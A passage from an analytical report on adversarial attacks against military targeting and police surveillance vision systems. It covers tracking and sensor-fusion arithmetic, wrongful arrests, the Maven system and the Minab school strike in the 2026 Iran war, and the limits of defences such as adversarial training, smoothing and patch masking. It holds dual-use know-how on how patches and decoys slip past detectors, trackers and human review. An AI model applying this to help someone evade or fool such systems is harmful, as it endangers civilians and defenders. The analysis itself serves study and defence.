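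The price of computing a pattern has also changed. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. The number-plate border described earlier, which AI assistants programmed, cost less than $100. Learning enough about the target and testing the pattern on it remain expensive. Tyres require neither, which seems to explain their appeal better than the price of graphics cards does.

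### What a computed pattern might add

The usual reply is that a computed pattern can fool a machine without alerting a person. Gilmer and colleagues found no real system that an attacker could beat only with an undetectable change, but they accept that a subtle one can be easier to deny and may stay in use longer. How much the extra time is worth depends on the defender. If a disguise works in a share $p$ of encounters, the defender notices it after $d$ days, and retraining then takes $r$ days and ends its usefulness, the disguise provides

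$$B = p\,(d + r)$$

days' worth of protection. Suppose a crude disguise works half the time and the defender notices it after 10 days, while a subtle pattern works 30% of the time and escapes notice for 60. With Moore's six months of retraining, about 180 days, the crude disguise provides 95 days of protection and the subtle one 72. If retraining takes two days, the figures are 6 and about 19. A slow defender gives the enemy little reason to be subtle.

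Zhang and colleagues assume a much faster defender than Moore does. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that a software update can reach the field within hours, although noticing the attack may take far longer. Under those conditions, making an attack hard to notice would be worth the extra effort.

RAND's audio test offers some support for the reply. When the team plotted the recordings by their main statistical differences, the clips with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed clearly separate groups, while clips with computed noise were much harder to tell from the originals. But people could not hear the small cut in sampling rate either, so the computed noise was better at evading a statistical check, not a listener. It was more distinctive in that it could make the software write a chosen false sentence while the recipient heard the true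 one, which static cannot do. An enemy who only wants to keep the message secret could encrypt it, but the RAND team excluded that option from the scenario.

The argument that computed patterns can escape human notice is weaker for vehicles. The patches in the car trials were bright printed sheets on roofs, and they looked at least as odd as zebra stripes. Clothing with a computed pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage is a better example, since a guard watching the video might see nothing unusual in it.

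## How a wrong output passes through a targeting or surveillance system

A missing or false box on one video frame can cause harm only through the later stages of the system. The detector usually sends its boxes to a tracker, which links them across frames into the path of a single object. Fusion software may compare that path with reports from other sensors, and a person may check the result before anyone fires a missile or stops a car. Each stage can correct an earlier error, pass it on or make it worse.

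### From single frames to a track

A tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next frame and matches the object to the nearest new box. If a box matches no prediction, the tracker starts a new track. Because detectors produce stray boxes, many trackers confirm a new track only after several detections in quick succession. They also keep a confirmed track through short gaps in detection, so a truck that passes behind a tree keeps its identity.

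The RAND team relied on tracking when it argued that patches cannot protect a moving vehicle. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a patch that works in 99% of frames would expose the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. If errors in different frames are unrelated, as they assumed, the chance that a vehicle stays in view for $t$ seconds at 30 frames a second without a single detection is

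$$P = 0.99^{30t}$$

A 10-second pass has 300 frames, which gives 4.9%. If all the frames succeed or fail together, the chance is 99%. Real video falls somewhere in between, depending on how long the outcome stays the same before the view changes enough to give the detector a fresh chance:

| Time before the outcome can change | Independent chances in 10 seconds | Chance of no detection |
|---|---|---|
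| One frame | 300 | 4.9% |
| Five frames | 60 | 54.7% |
| One second | 10 | 90.4% |
| The whole pass | 1 | 99.0% |

If the system gets one independent chance a second to detect the vehicle, the vehicle escapes detection in nine passes out of ten. A drone circling at a constant height changes its distance and angle slowly, so its chances are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. RAND's 3.3 seconds is therefore the best case for the defender. The 99% figure is also hypothetical, since the team's patches failed outdoors.

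A single detection is also not enough to establish a track. Suppose the tracker confirms a track after three detections within five frames. If the detector finds an ordinary truck in 90% of frames, the truck meets this requirement in 99.1% of five-frame stretches. With the 99% patch and independent errors, the chance of meeting it at any point in the 10 seconds is below 0.3%. The requirement is meant to filter out false detections, but it also filters out the rare correct detections of the patched truck.

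A looser rule would keep these detections, but a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres in 3.3 seconds, so the software would have to decide whether two boxes 33 metres apart show the same vehicle. That is easy on an empty desert road but hard in town traffic. Software that stores every weak detection and later looks for ones that line up along a road might be able to do it.

Breaking an existing track is harder for an attacker than preventing one from forming, so a crew does better to cover its truck with the pattern before the drone arrives. If the tracker runs at 30 frames per second and drops an object after one second without a detection, the pattern has to work in 30 consecutive frames to break the track. If errors are independent between frames, a pattern that works in 90% of frames has a 4% chance of working for a given full second, and one that works in 99% of frames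 has a 74% chance.

A system that keeps changing an object's label can fail to track it, even when the sensors detect it. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Nobody had tampered with the scene. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its label for her at least six times, and each time it discarded her earlier positions. Whenever the label was "other", it treated her as stationary. When it finally labelled her correctly, it had too few past positions to predict that she would cross the car's path.

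Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changes. Against a tracker with the old design, a pattern that made a vehicle's label keep switching between truck, bus and building could have the same effect as hiding the vehicle. A tracker that ignores labels when it links boxes would not have this weakness.

### Combining several sensors

RAND expects sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors into one judgement, to defeat most attacks, since a printed patch means nothing to a radar. How well this works depends on the rule for combining the outputs. Take three sensors that each miss 10% of targets and raise a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, all independently. An attack then raises one sensor's misses to 95%. If the system accepts a detection from any sensor, it finds a target with probability

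$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.9905$$

If it needs a majority, either the two healthy sensors must both detect the target, or one of them must agree with the attacked sensor:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times (2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.819$$

| Detections required | Targets found, no attack | One sensor attacked | Two sensors attacked | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.0% | 3.0% |
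| Two of three | 97.2% | 81.9% | 8.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.0001% |

Accepting a detection from any single sensor makes the attack almost harmless, but it produces about 100 times as many false alarms as voting. If the system examines 10,000 scenes a day and 20 of them contain a target, staff receive about 296 false alarms when any single detection is accepted and three with voting. If each alert takes two minutes to check, checking all the alerts would take ten and a half hours a day without voting and about 40 minutes with it. A short-staffed unit will prefer voting, but voting fails if an enemy can attack two sensors.

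Forces can also save effort by letting one sensor direct another, such as by pointing a radar only where a camera has already found something. If an adversarial attack makes the camera miss 95% of targets, a radar that detects 90% of what it is pointed at leaves the pair finding 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of them, and even a perfect radar would raise that only to 5%. This arrangement filters out false positives well but gives no protection against the camera's false negatives.

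Real sensors do not fail independently. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems in the Uber accident failed to identify the woman correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. They point out that a case unusual for one system may be unusual for another. If 5% of targets are under cover that blocks all three sensors, no rule for combining the sensors' outputs can find more than 95% of targets, with or without an attack.

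Adversarial attacks can fool two kinds of sensor at once. In 2021 Cao and colleagues computed the shape of a 3D-printed road obstacle so that self-driving software missed it with both its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Changing an object's shape alters both the picture and the laser reflections. RAND's 2022 statement that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor was therefore already out of date. The patterned clothes of 2026 described earlier also evaded detectors that merge visible and thermal images.

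Both attacks work at short range. A single pattern is unlikely to fool both a camera and a radar from several kilometres away, but an attacker can use a separate measure against each sensor. A crew could cover the roof to fool the camera, set up reflectors to fool the radar, and keep its radios off to defeat a receiver that detects radio traffic. The figures for two attacked sensors apply whether the attacker uses two separate measures or one object that fools both.

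Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing the vote with software that maintains its own model of the objects in a scene and tries to match every new detection to it, whatever the label. Such software can also use disagreements between sensors as evidence, which a system that only counts votes discards. In the example above, the camera misses a target that the other two sensors detect in 8% of cases normally and in 77% under attack. Over 20 targets, that means about 15 disagreements instead of one or two, which is a strong sign that something is wrong with the camera's results.

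### What reviewers see and what they miss

In RAND's scenario, people can look at only a small share of the incoming data, so the software searches all of it and staff confirm its positive detections. A false negative produces no detection for them to confirm, so the software doesn't direct anyone to the frame that shows the truck, even though an analyst who opened it might recognise the truck at once.

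Random checks can take days to reveal an attack. Suppose 20 scenes a day contain a hidden truck and staff check 1% of the scenes that raised no alert. They have an 18% chance of opening at least one scene with a hidden truck on the first day, and a 63% chance within five days. Zhang and colleagues say that the time needed to notice an attack varies greatly, depending on luck and how often staff make such checks. They advise the Pentagon to assign people to watch its models for patterns of failure.

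False positives reach the reviewers, and an enemy can exploit that. Zhang and colleagues expect that enough decoys would take up so much staff time that the force would have to ignore its AI system altogether. They also see a drawback for the enemy, because each decoy a reviewer recognises becomes a training example for the next version of the model. The defender learns nothing from a false negative that nobody notices.

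For civilians, false positives are the more dangerous error. Under the rule that accepts any single detection, only 20 of the 316 daily alerts are real targets. If reviewers reject 95% of the false alerts, about 15 a day still get through, compared with 20 real targets. If they reject 99%, about three get through.

How many false alerts human reviewers reject depends on how much time they have and how far they trust the machine. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that American military officials worry about over-reliance on AI, which they describe with the phrase "The computer said to do this." Kunertova concludes that people are the most vulnerable element of military AI, partly because shorter timelines make clear thinking harder.

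### Wrongful stops and arrests

Police searches with face recognition show how a human check can repeat a machine's error. If software compares a picture with a gallery of a million faces and wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000, each search returns about ten innocent people. The culprit may not be in the gallery. An adversarial pattern can create the same situation. If a thief wears glasses that prevent a match with his own photograph, the search can still return a list of candidates, but all of them are other people.

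In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed. A face recognition search using a blurred still from a shop camera had returned an old driving-licence photograph of him. Police then showed a line-up of six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked him. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

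The software had searched a large collection for a man who resembled the thief, so the contractor, comparing the same pictures, was likely to see the same resemblance. The contractor's choice was therefore not independent confirmation, though it appeared to be. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face search or a photo line-up that directly follows one.

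A correct reading of a number plate can also lead to a wrongful stop. In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, drew their guns on a woman and four girls after an alert about their car's plate. The alert was for a stolen motorcycle from Montana with the same number. The officers could have prevented the stop by comparing the alert with the car in front of them.

Neither case is known to have involved an adversarial example, but both show what could happen to someone wrongly identified because of an impersonation attack. An officer who accepts a false match from a blurred picture will probably also accept one that an attacker caused deliberately.

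### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System to combine radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. For each target, Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike and proposed a method of attack.

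The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had compressed work that once took hours or days into seconds.

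These rates don't measure how long anyone spent on a single target, because many people work at once and much of the preparation came earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the time operators had to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects when one system does so much to turn intelligence into recommendations. Similarly, an adversarial pattern that reliably fools a detector would produce the same error for every unit that uses the detector.

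Maven's recognition models make many mistakes even when no one is trying to deceive them. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish version of a Military Times article, reports that the models are about 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that the models' accuracy falls below 30% in poor conditions. These Pentagon figures date from 2024, so the models used in the war may have been more accurate.

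The military's procedures differ by type of target, according to former officials who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Fixed sites come from a list that the military has compiled over decades and its lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each site again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, so an adversarial pattern would matter most for those, and there is also less time to check them.

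### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, which had once included the school building.

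The American databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to sources who spoke to CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. The military also missed a note that identified the Minab site as a school, according to The Decoder.

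AI's role is less certain. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who had overlooked a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images and missed public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made that error. Six months later, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. O'Connor also cites press reports of over-reliance on AI.

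These accounts are compatible. People put the wrong entry on the list and failed to correct it, and a fast system may have made it easier to act on the entry without checking it again. Nobody outside the government can judge how much the system's speed contributed until the Pentagon releases its findings, which it had not done by 26 November. None of these reports attributes the error to an adversarial input.

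The Minab strike is therefore evidence about human review rather than about fooled detectors. The error concerned a fixed building, and the strike went ahead even though the platform displayed warnings. A false detection of a moving vehicle would trigger no such warning and would give reviewers less time to question it. However, an enemy trying to provoke a mistaken strike has to get a new error past people looking at current images, whereas the Minab error had been in the files for years.

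The military was also slow to study what had gone wrong. After a notable strike, analysts almost always carry out a third, fullest stage of damage assessment that uses all available imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered one for this strike by early July, according to Cohen's sources. One US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

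Adversarial attacks make it more important to investigate mistakes, because an attacked model and a faulty one can produce the same wrong output. Kunertova warns that as military AI becomes more complex, armies will find it hard to distinguish foreign interference from ordinary system failure. An army that doesn't investigate closely could mistake an enemy's attack for a software fault, or never discover that it had hit a decoy.

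### What the law requires before a strike

The main written rule is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When in doubt about whether a school or similar building is in military use, they must presume it is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the duties to verify and to cancel as customary law, which binds every state.

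"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty demands less of a missile crew about to fire than of planners who have had years to study a building. Time pressure is a poor excuse for Minab, because the warnings were on the platform and the school had its own website.

Failing to verify a target is a war crime only if the attacker wilfully directed the attack against civilians or civilian objects, or launched it indiscriminately, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said that the United States had launched "indiscriminate attacks", including the one on the school (Jeyaretnam, *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, 2026). The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that war crimes had taken place (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts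 cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). A criminal court would apply a higher standard.

These rules put the duty to verify on people, though they do not mention adversarial examples. What those people can reasonably be expected to check depends partly on what they know. A commander who knows that a pattern can make a detector label a bus as a launcher has good reason not to treat a confidence score as verification. Opening the original image takes seconds and would expose many patterns that fool only software. To catch a decoy good enough to fool a person as well, the reviewer needs a second source that the enemy is unlikely to have prepared for, such as a different sensor or a record of what the object did over the previous hours.

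## Defences built into the model and their limits

A model that resisted adversarial examples would leave fewer errors for extra sensors and human reviewers to catch. Researchers have built hundreds of models meant to resist them, but later attacks defeated most of the early defences. The defences that held up cover only certain perturbations up to a stated size, and they reduce accuracy or add computing time even when nobody is attacking.

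### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that keep the loss low on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it low on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. Outside them, the engineer picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of this worst loss over pictures $x$ with labels $y$. The software alternates between the two steps. It attacks each picture in a batch with projected gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. This changes the model slightly, so the software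 computes new perturbations for the next batch.

If the highest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause on a picture were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could change the picture's label. Nobody can compute the true worst case for a large network, so training relies on the worst perturbation that a short search can find. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team still labelled 46% of pictures correctly under the team's strongest attack, while an undefended network labelled almost none correctly. The team also found that a network needs far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

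With the usual ten attack steps, the search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Training the paper's best model also required 300 million synthetic pictures, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 60,000.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by robust accuracy, the share of pictures they still get right under attack. It uses AutoAttack, the bundle of strong attacks mentioned earlier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three test sets as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

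| Test set | Largest change, in brightness levels | Robust accuracy | Same model, clean pictures | Best ordinary model, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On clean (unattacked) CIFAR-10 images, the leading robust model makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary one, partly because the two models have different designs. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models with the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A surveillance unit using a robust model would have to accept lower accuracy on all its ordinary footage, even if nobody ever attacked it. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so newer, unlisted models may do better.

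More computing power seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million pictures each, and fitted curves to the results. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the curves flatten near 90%. People also scored about 90% in a small test on attacked pictures, because some perturbations had changed what the picture appeared to show. The last ten points therefore reflect a fault in the test rather than in the models. Matching people would still take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best model used. This forecast is fragile because it goes so far beyond the data, and a better training method could overturn it.

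For physical attacks, the more serious weakness is the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. The CIFAR-10 models were trained against changes of at most 8 brightness levels. A printed patch can change the values it covers by 128 levels, and the training gives no assurance against such a patch. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noted that training only on attacks that cap the change to each pixel gives limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leaderboard models against several kinds of limit and reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points for the worst case.

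Engineers can include patches in $\mathcal{S}$, the set of perturbations used in adversarial training, but this training has worked less well for object detectors than for classifiers. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that one published attempt lowered clean mAP, the detector's mean average precision on unaltered images, by 36%. Wang, Lau and colleagues also tried adversarial training on a few hundred aerial images, but it was so unstable and the results were so poor in every setting that they left out the figures.

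### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence can make an attack fail without making the model more reliable. Suppose software rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before passing the picture to a classifier. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always rounds back to the same level, so the output stays the same and the computed gradient is zero. The attack software uses the gradient to decide how to change the picture, so it stops. But a change large enough to push pixels into the next level still reaches the classifier and can produce a wrong label.

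Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a proof of robustness, and each had reportedly withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. The researchers found that seven appeared to work because they depended on gradients that were missing, random or unusable.

Athalye's team had a remedy for each problem. Where a defence included a step such as rounding, they ran the real defence to get the output but computed the gradient as if the step changed nothing. This works because the cleaned picture is close to the original. Where a defence made random changes to the picture, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, the same method that makes a printed pattern work from several angles. Some defences passed the picture through a network repeatedly until the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.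 For these, they rewrote the calculation in other variables so that the gradient no longer passed through the loop.

These attacks completely broke six of the seven defences that hid gradients and partly broke the other. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two, and to 55% for the last, which was tested on handwritten digits. Adversarial training as Mądry's team designed it, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%.

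Papernot and colleagues found that hiding a model's gradients doesn't stop an attack computed on a surrogate model. If such an attack works better than one computed on the defended model itself, testers have a warning that the second attack is probably failing for technical reasons. The clearest sign of this kind of failure is an attack that still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on how much it can change each pixel. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture with a different one, so the attack should always succeed.

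By 2020 nearly every new defence came with adaptive tests by its inventors, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences. Most were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model. One, published two years after the ICLR study, was designed to destroy the model's gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero.

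Many inventors had missed weaknesses in their own defences because they reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had designed their attack to maximise a loss that did not track success, so even the highest possible loss could yield a picture that the model still labelled correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone.

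Stacking defences does not solve the problem of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks that beat several combined defences with small perturbations, and the combinations were little harder to beat than their component defences used alone. Stacking defences differs from sensor fusion, which combines sensors that measure different things, such as a radar and a camera.

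Tramèr's team concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. RobustBench's organisers are more optimistic. They argue that a standard attack gives a mostly accurate estimate of robustness if the leaderboard restricts which kinds of model may enter, and they invite adaptive attacks as a further check. Both positions are reasonable, but a ministry buying a detector cannot assume that the product would meet the leaderboard's restrictions.

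Language-model agents can now break some published defences without human help. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), one agent broke 75% of the defences written as homework exercises but only 13% of the real ones, while a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. Today's models are much better programmers than those of early 2025, so the need for skilled labour, which protected many weak defences, is probably shrinking.

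Gradients can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied models that read marks on ballots. After training, some were so confident that the computer rounded their two outputs to exactly 1 and 0. This made the gradient zero, so the models looked robust. A modified loss restored the gradient. Automatic checks catch many such cases, and the one in *Auto-ART* flagged 11 of 12 known examples.

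Misleading the attacker may be more useful when the attacker can only submit pictures and read the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that adds a constant bias to the attacker's estimate, based on those scores, of how to change the picture. Averaging many answers removes random noise but not this bias, and the defence resisted two adaptive attacks better than two earlier methods did. It does not protect against a pattern that the attacker computed elsewhere and painted on a roof without querying the model.

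### Randomised smoothing

The evidence for the defences described so far is that particular attacks failed against them. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the output. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the strongest guarantee that this method can give.

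The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all, and outputs the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up. The winning label then cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

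A perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts a share $p$ into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 90% gives 1.28. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner has 90% and a single runner-up has 10%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the classifier must give many of the new copies the same label as before. In the worst case, all its errors lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the cloud. Even then, the winning share after a perturbation of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is at least

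$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the winning share from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the vote is tied. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a whole picture. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, the perturbation can change each by 0.64 ÷ √150,528 = 0.0017, which is under half a grey level out of 255. A patch is far outside the guarantee. If it covers 1% of the picture and changes each of its 1,505 values by 0.5, its length is

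$$\sqrt{1{,}505 \times 0.5^2} \approx 19.4$$

or about 30 times the radius. With the same 90% majority, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 15 to cover it, which is 15 times the whole range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything in such a picture.

Much smaller guarantees already cost a lot of accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

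| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The vote also takes time, because software can only estimate the winning share from a sample, and a small sample gives only a small radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the true share is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 at a noise level of 0.5. For video at 30 frames a second, that means 30,000 predictions a second. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested a version of smoothing made for detectors on overhead pictures of cars. The detector's average confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.46 when they added patches of random noise, without any attack.

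### Masking out the patch

Since a patch changes a few pixels a lot, a better defence is to cover those pixels. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover every possible place in turn. Their method works with any image classifier and has two rounds:

1. The software covers one region of the picture with a blank square mask, has the classifier label the rest, and repeats this for every mask in a fixed set. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
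2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If all the resulting labels agree with the minority label, it outputs that label. If no minority label passes, it outputs the majority label.

The masks must be large enough that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask has to be $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. A patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 picture is about 32 pixels wide. If there are six masks in each direction and they start 33 pixels apart, they must be 64 pixels wide, so each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the picture.

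If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, the output is proven to stay correct whatever patch an attacker adds. At least one mask covers the patch completely and gives the correct label, so the first round can never agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label fails the second round because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second round because the mask that covers the patch gives that label with every second mask.

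On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, and its proof guaranteed a correct label for 62.1% of pictures despite any square patch covering up to 2% of the area. Earlier certified patch defences labelled only about 55% of clean pictures correctly. However, checking whether the proof covers a picture requires the correct label, so the 62.1% could only be measured on a labelled test set, and an analyst cannot know whether a new frame is protected.

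The guarantee also depends on the defender's estimate of the patch size. Xiang and colleagues assume one square patch no larger than that estimate, though they also adapted the method to other shapes and to two patches. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that give several labels to one picture, but still needs an upper estimate of patch size. Three strips of paper around a car would break the single-square assumption, and a mask that removed a pattern covering all of a person's clothes would also remove most of the person.

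Masks can also hide the only part of the picture that matters. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, against patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary classifiers, the proof covered only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in one test, because a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the classifiers on pictures with pairs of masks already on them, especially near the centre, raised this share to between 53.5% and 60.0% of signs.

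In the same experiments, PatchCleanser with an ordinary classifier was slightly less accurate against actual patches (74.6%) than no defence (76.6%). With the new training it reached 85.7%. The patches were all digital, and Saxena and colleagues computed them against the undefended model, so an adaptive attacker might lower the 85.7%, though not below the certified 60.0%. Checking each picture took 666 predictions, one for every mask and pair of masks.

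A small vehicle in an overhead picture poses the same problem as the digits on a sign. Suppose a car is 100 pixels long in a picture 640 pixels square and has a patch 27 pixels wide on its roof. To cover every possible patch position with 36 masks, each mask would have to be 129 pixels wide and could hide the entire car. Masks 40 pixels wide would leave most of the car visible, but the defence would need 1,936 of them and, in the worst case, would have to test nearly 1.9 million combinations. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce the computation such defences need, but it cannot make a mask smaller than the patch.

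Certified defences for object detectors remain rare. Wang, Lau and colleagues cite work showing that one of them, ObjectSeeker, breaks down when the attacker uses several patches or a large one. Proofs of robustness are currently available for classifiers attacked with a small patch, but military drones mostly need detectors, and an attacker can use a larger patch.

### Finding patches and cleaning images

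Another approach is to find the patch and erase it before the detector runs. One method, SAC, trains a second network to locate patches, but attackers can design new patches against that network too. Van Etten's patch detector had the same weakness. Other methods look for statistical oddities. Jedi searches for areas with unusually dense detail, and PAD for areas that have little in common with their surroundings or compress differently.

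Wang, Lau and colleagues tested PAD on overhead pictures of cars with patches designed for printing. In one picture with two patched cars, PAD found and covered only one patch, and the detector still missed the car with the covered patch. The researchers suspect that smooth patches look too normal for PAD to find, especially near cluttered areas such as building sites.

JPEG compression fails for a similar reason. SHIELD, a defence based on it, worked well against patches of random noise because compression removes fine detail. But attackers already avoid fine detail so that their patterns survive printing and blur, and such patterns also survive compression. Against them, the detector performed about as well with SHIELD as without it.

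Newer cleaning methods use a neural network to compress the picture and then rebuild it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested several of these with adaptive attacks. The robust accuracy of one method collapsed because it had only hidden its gradients. Methods that rebuild realistic-looking pictures lost only a little accuracy, which is stronger evidence of robustness than most cleaning defences have. But with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, attacks using an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than attacks using the true one, a sign that part of the apparent robustness came from hidden gradients. The tests used slight changes across the whole picture, not patches.

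### ARMOR on real cars

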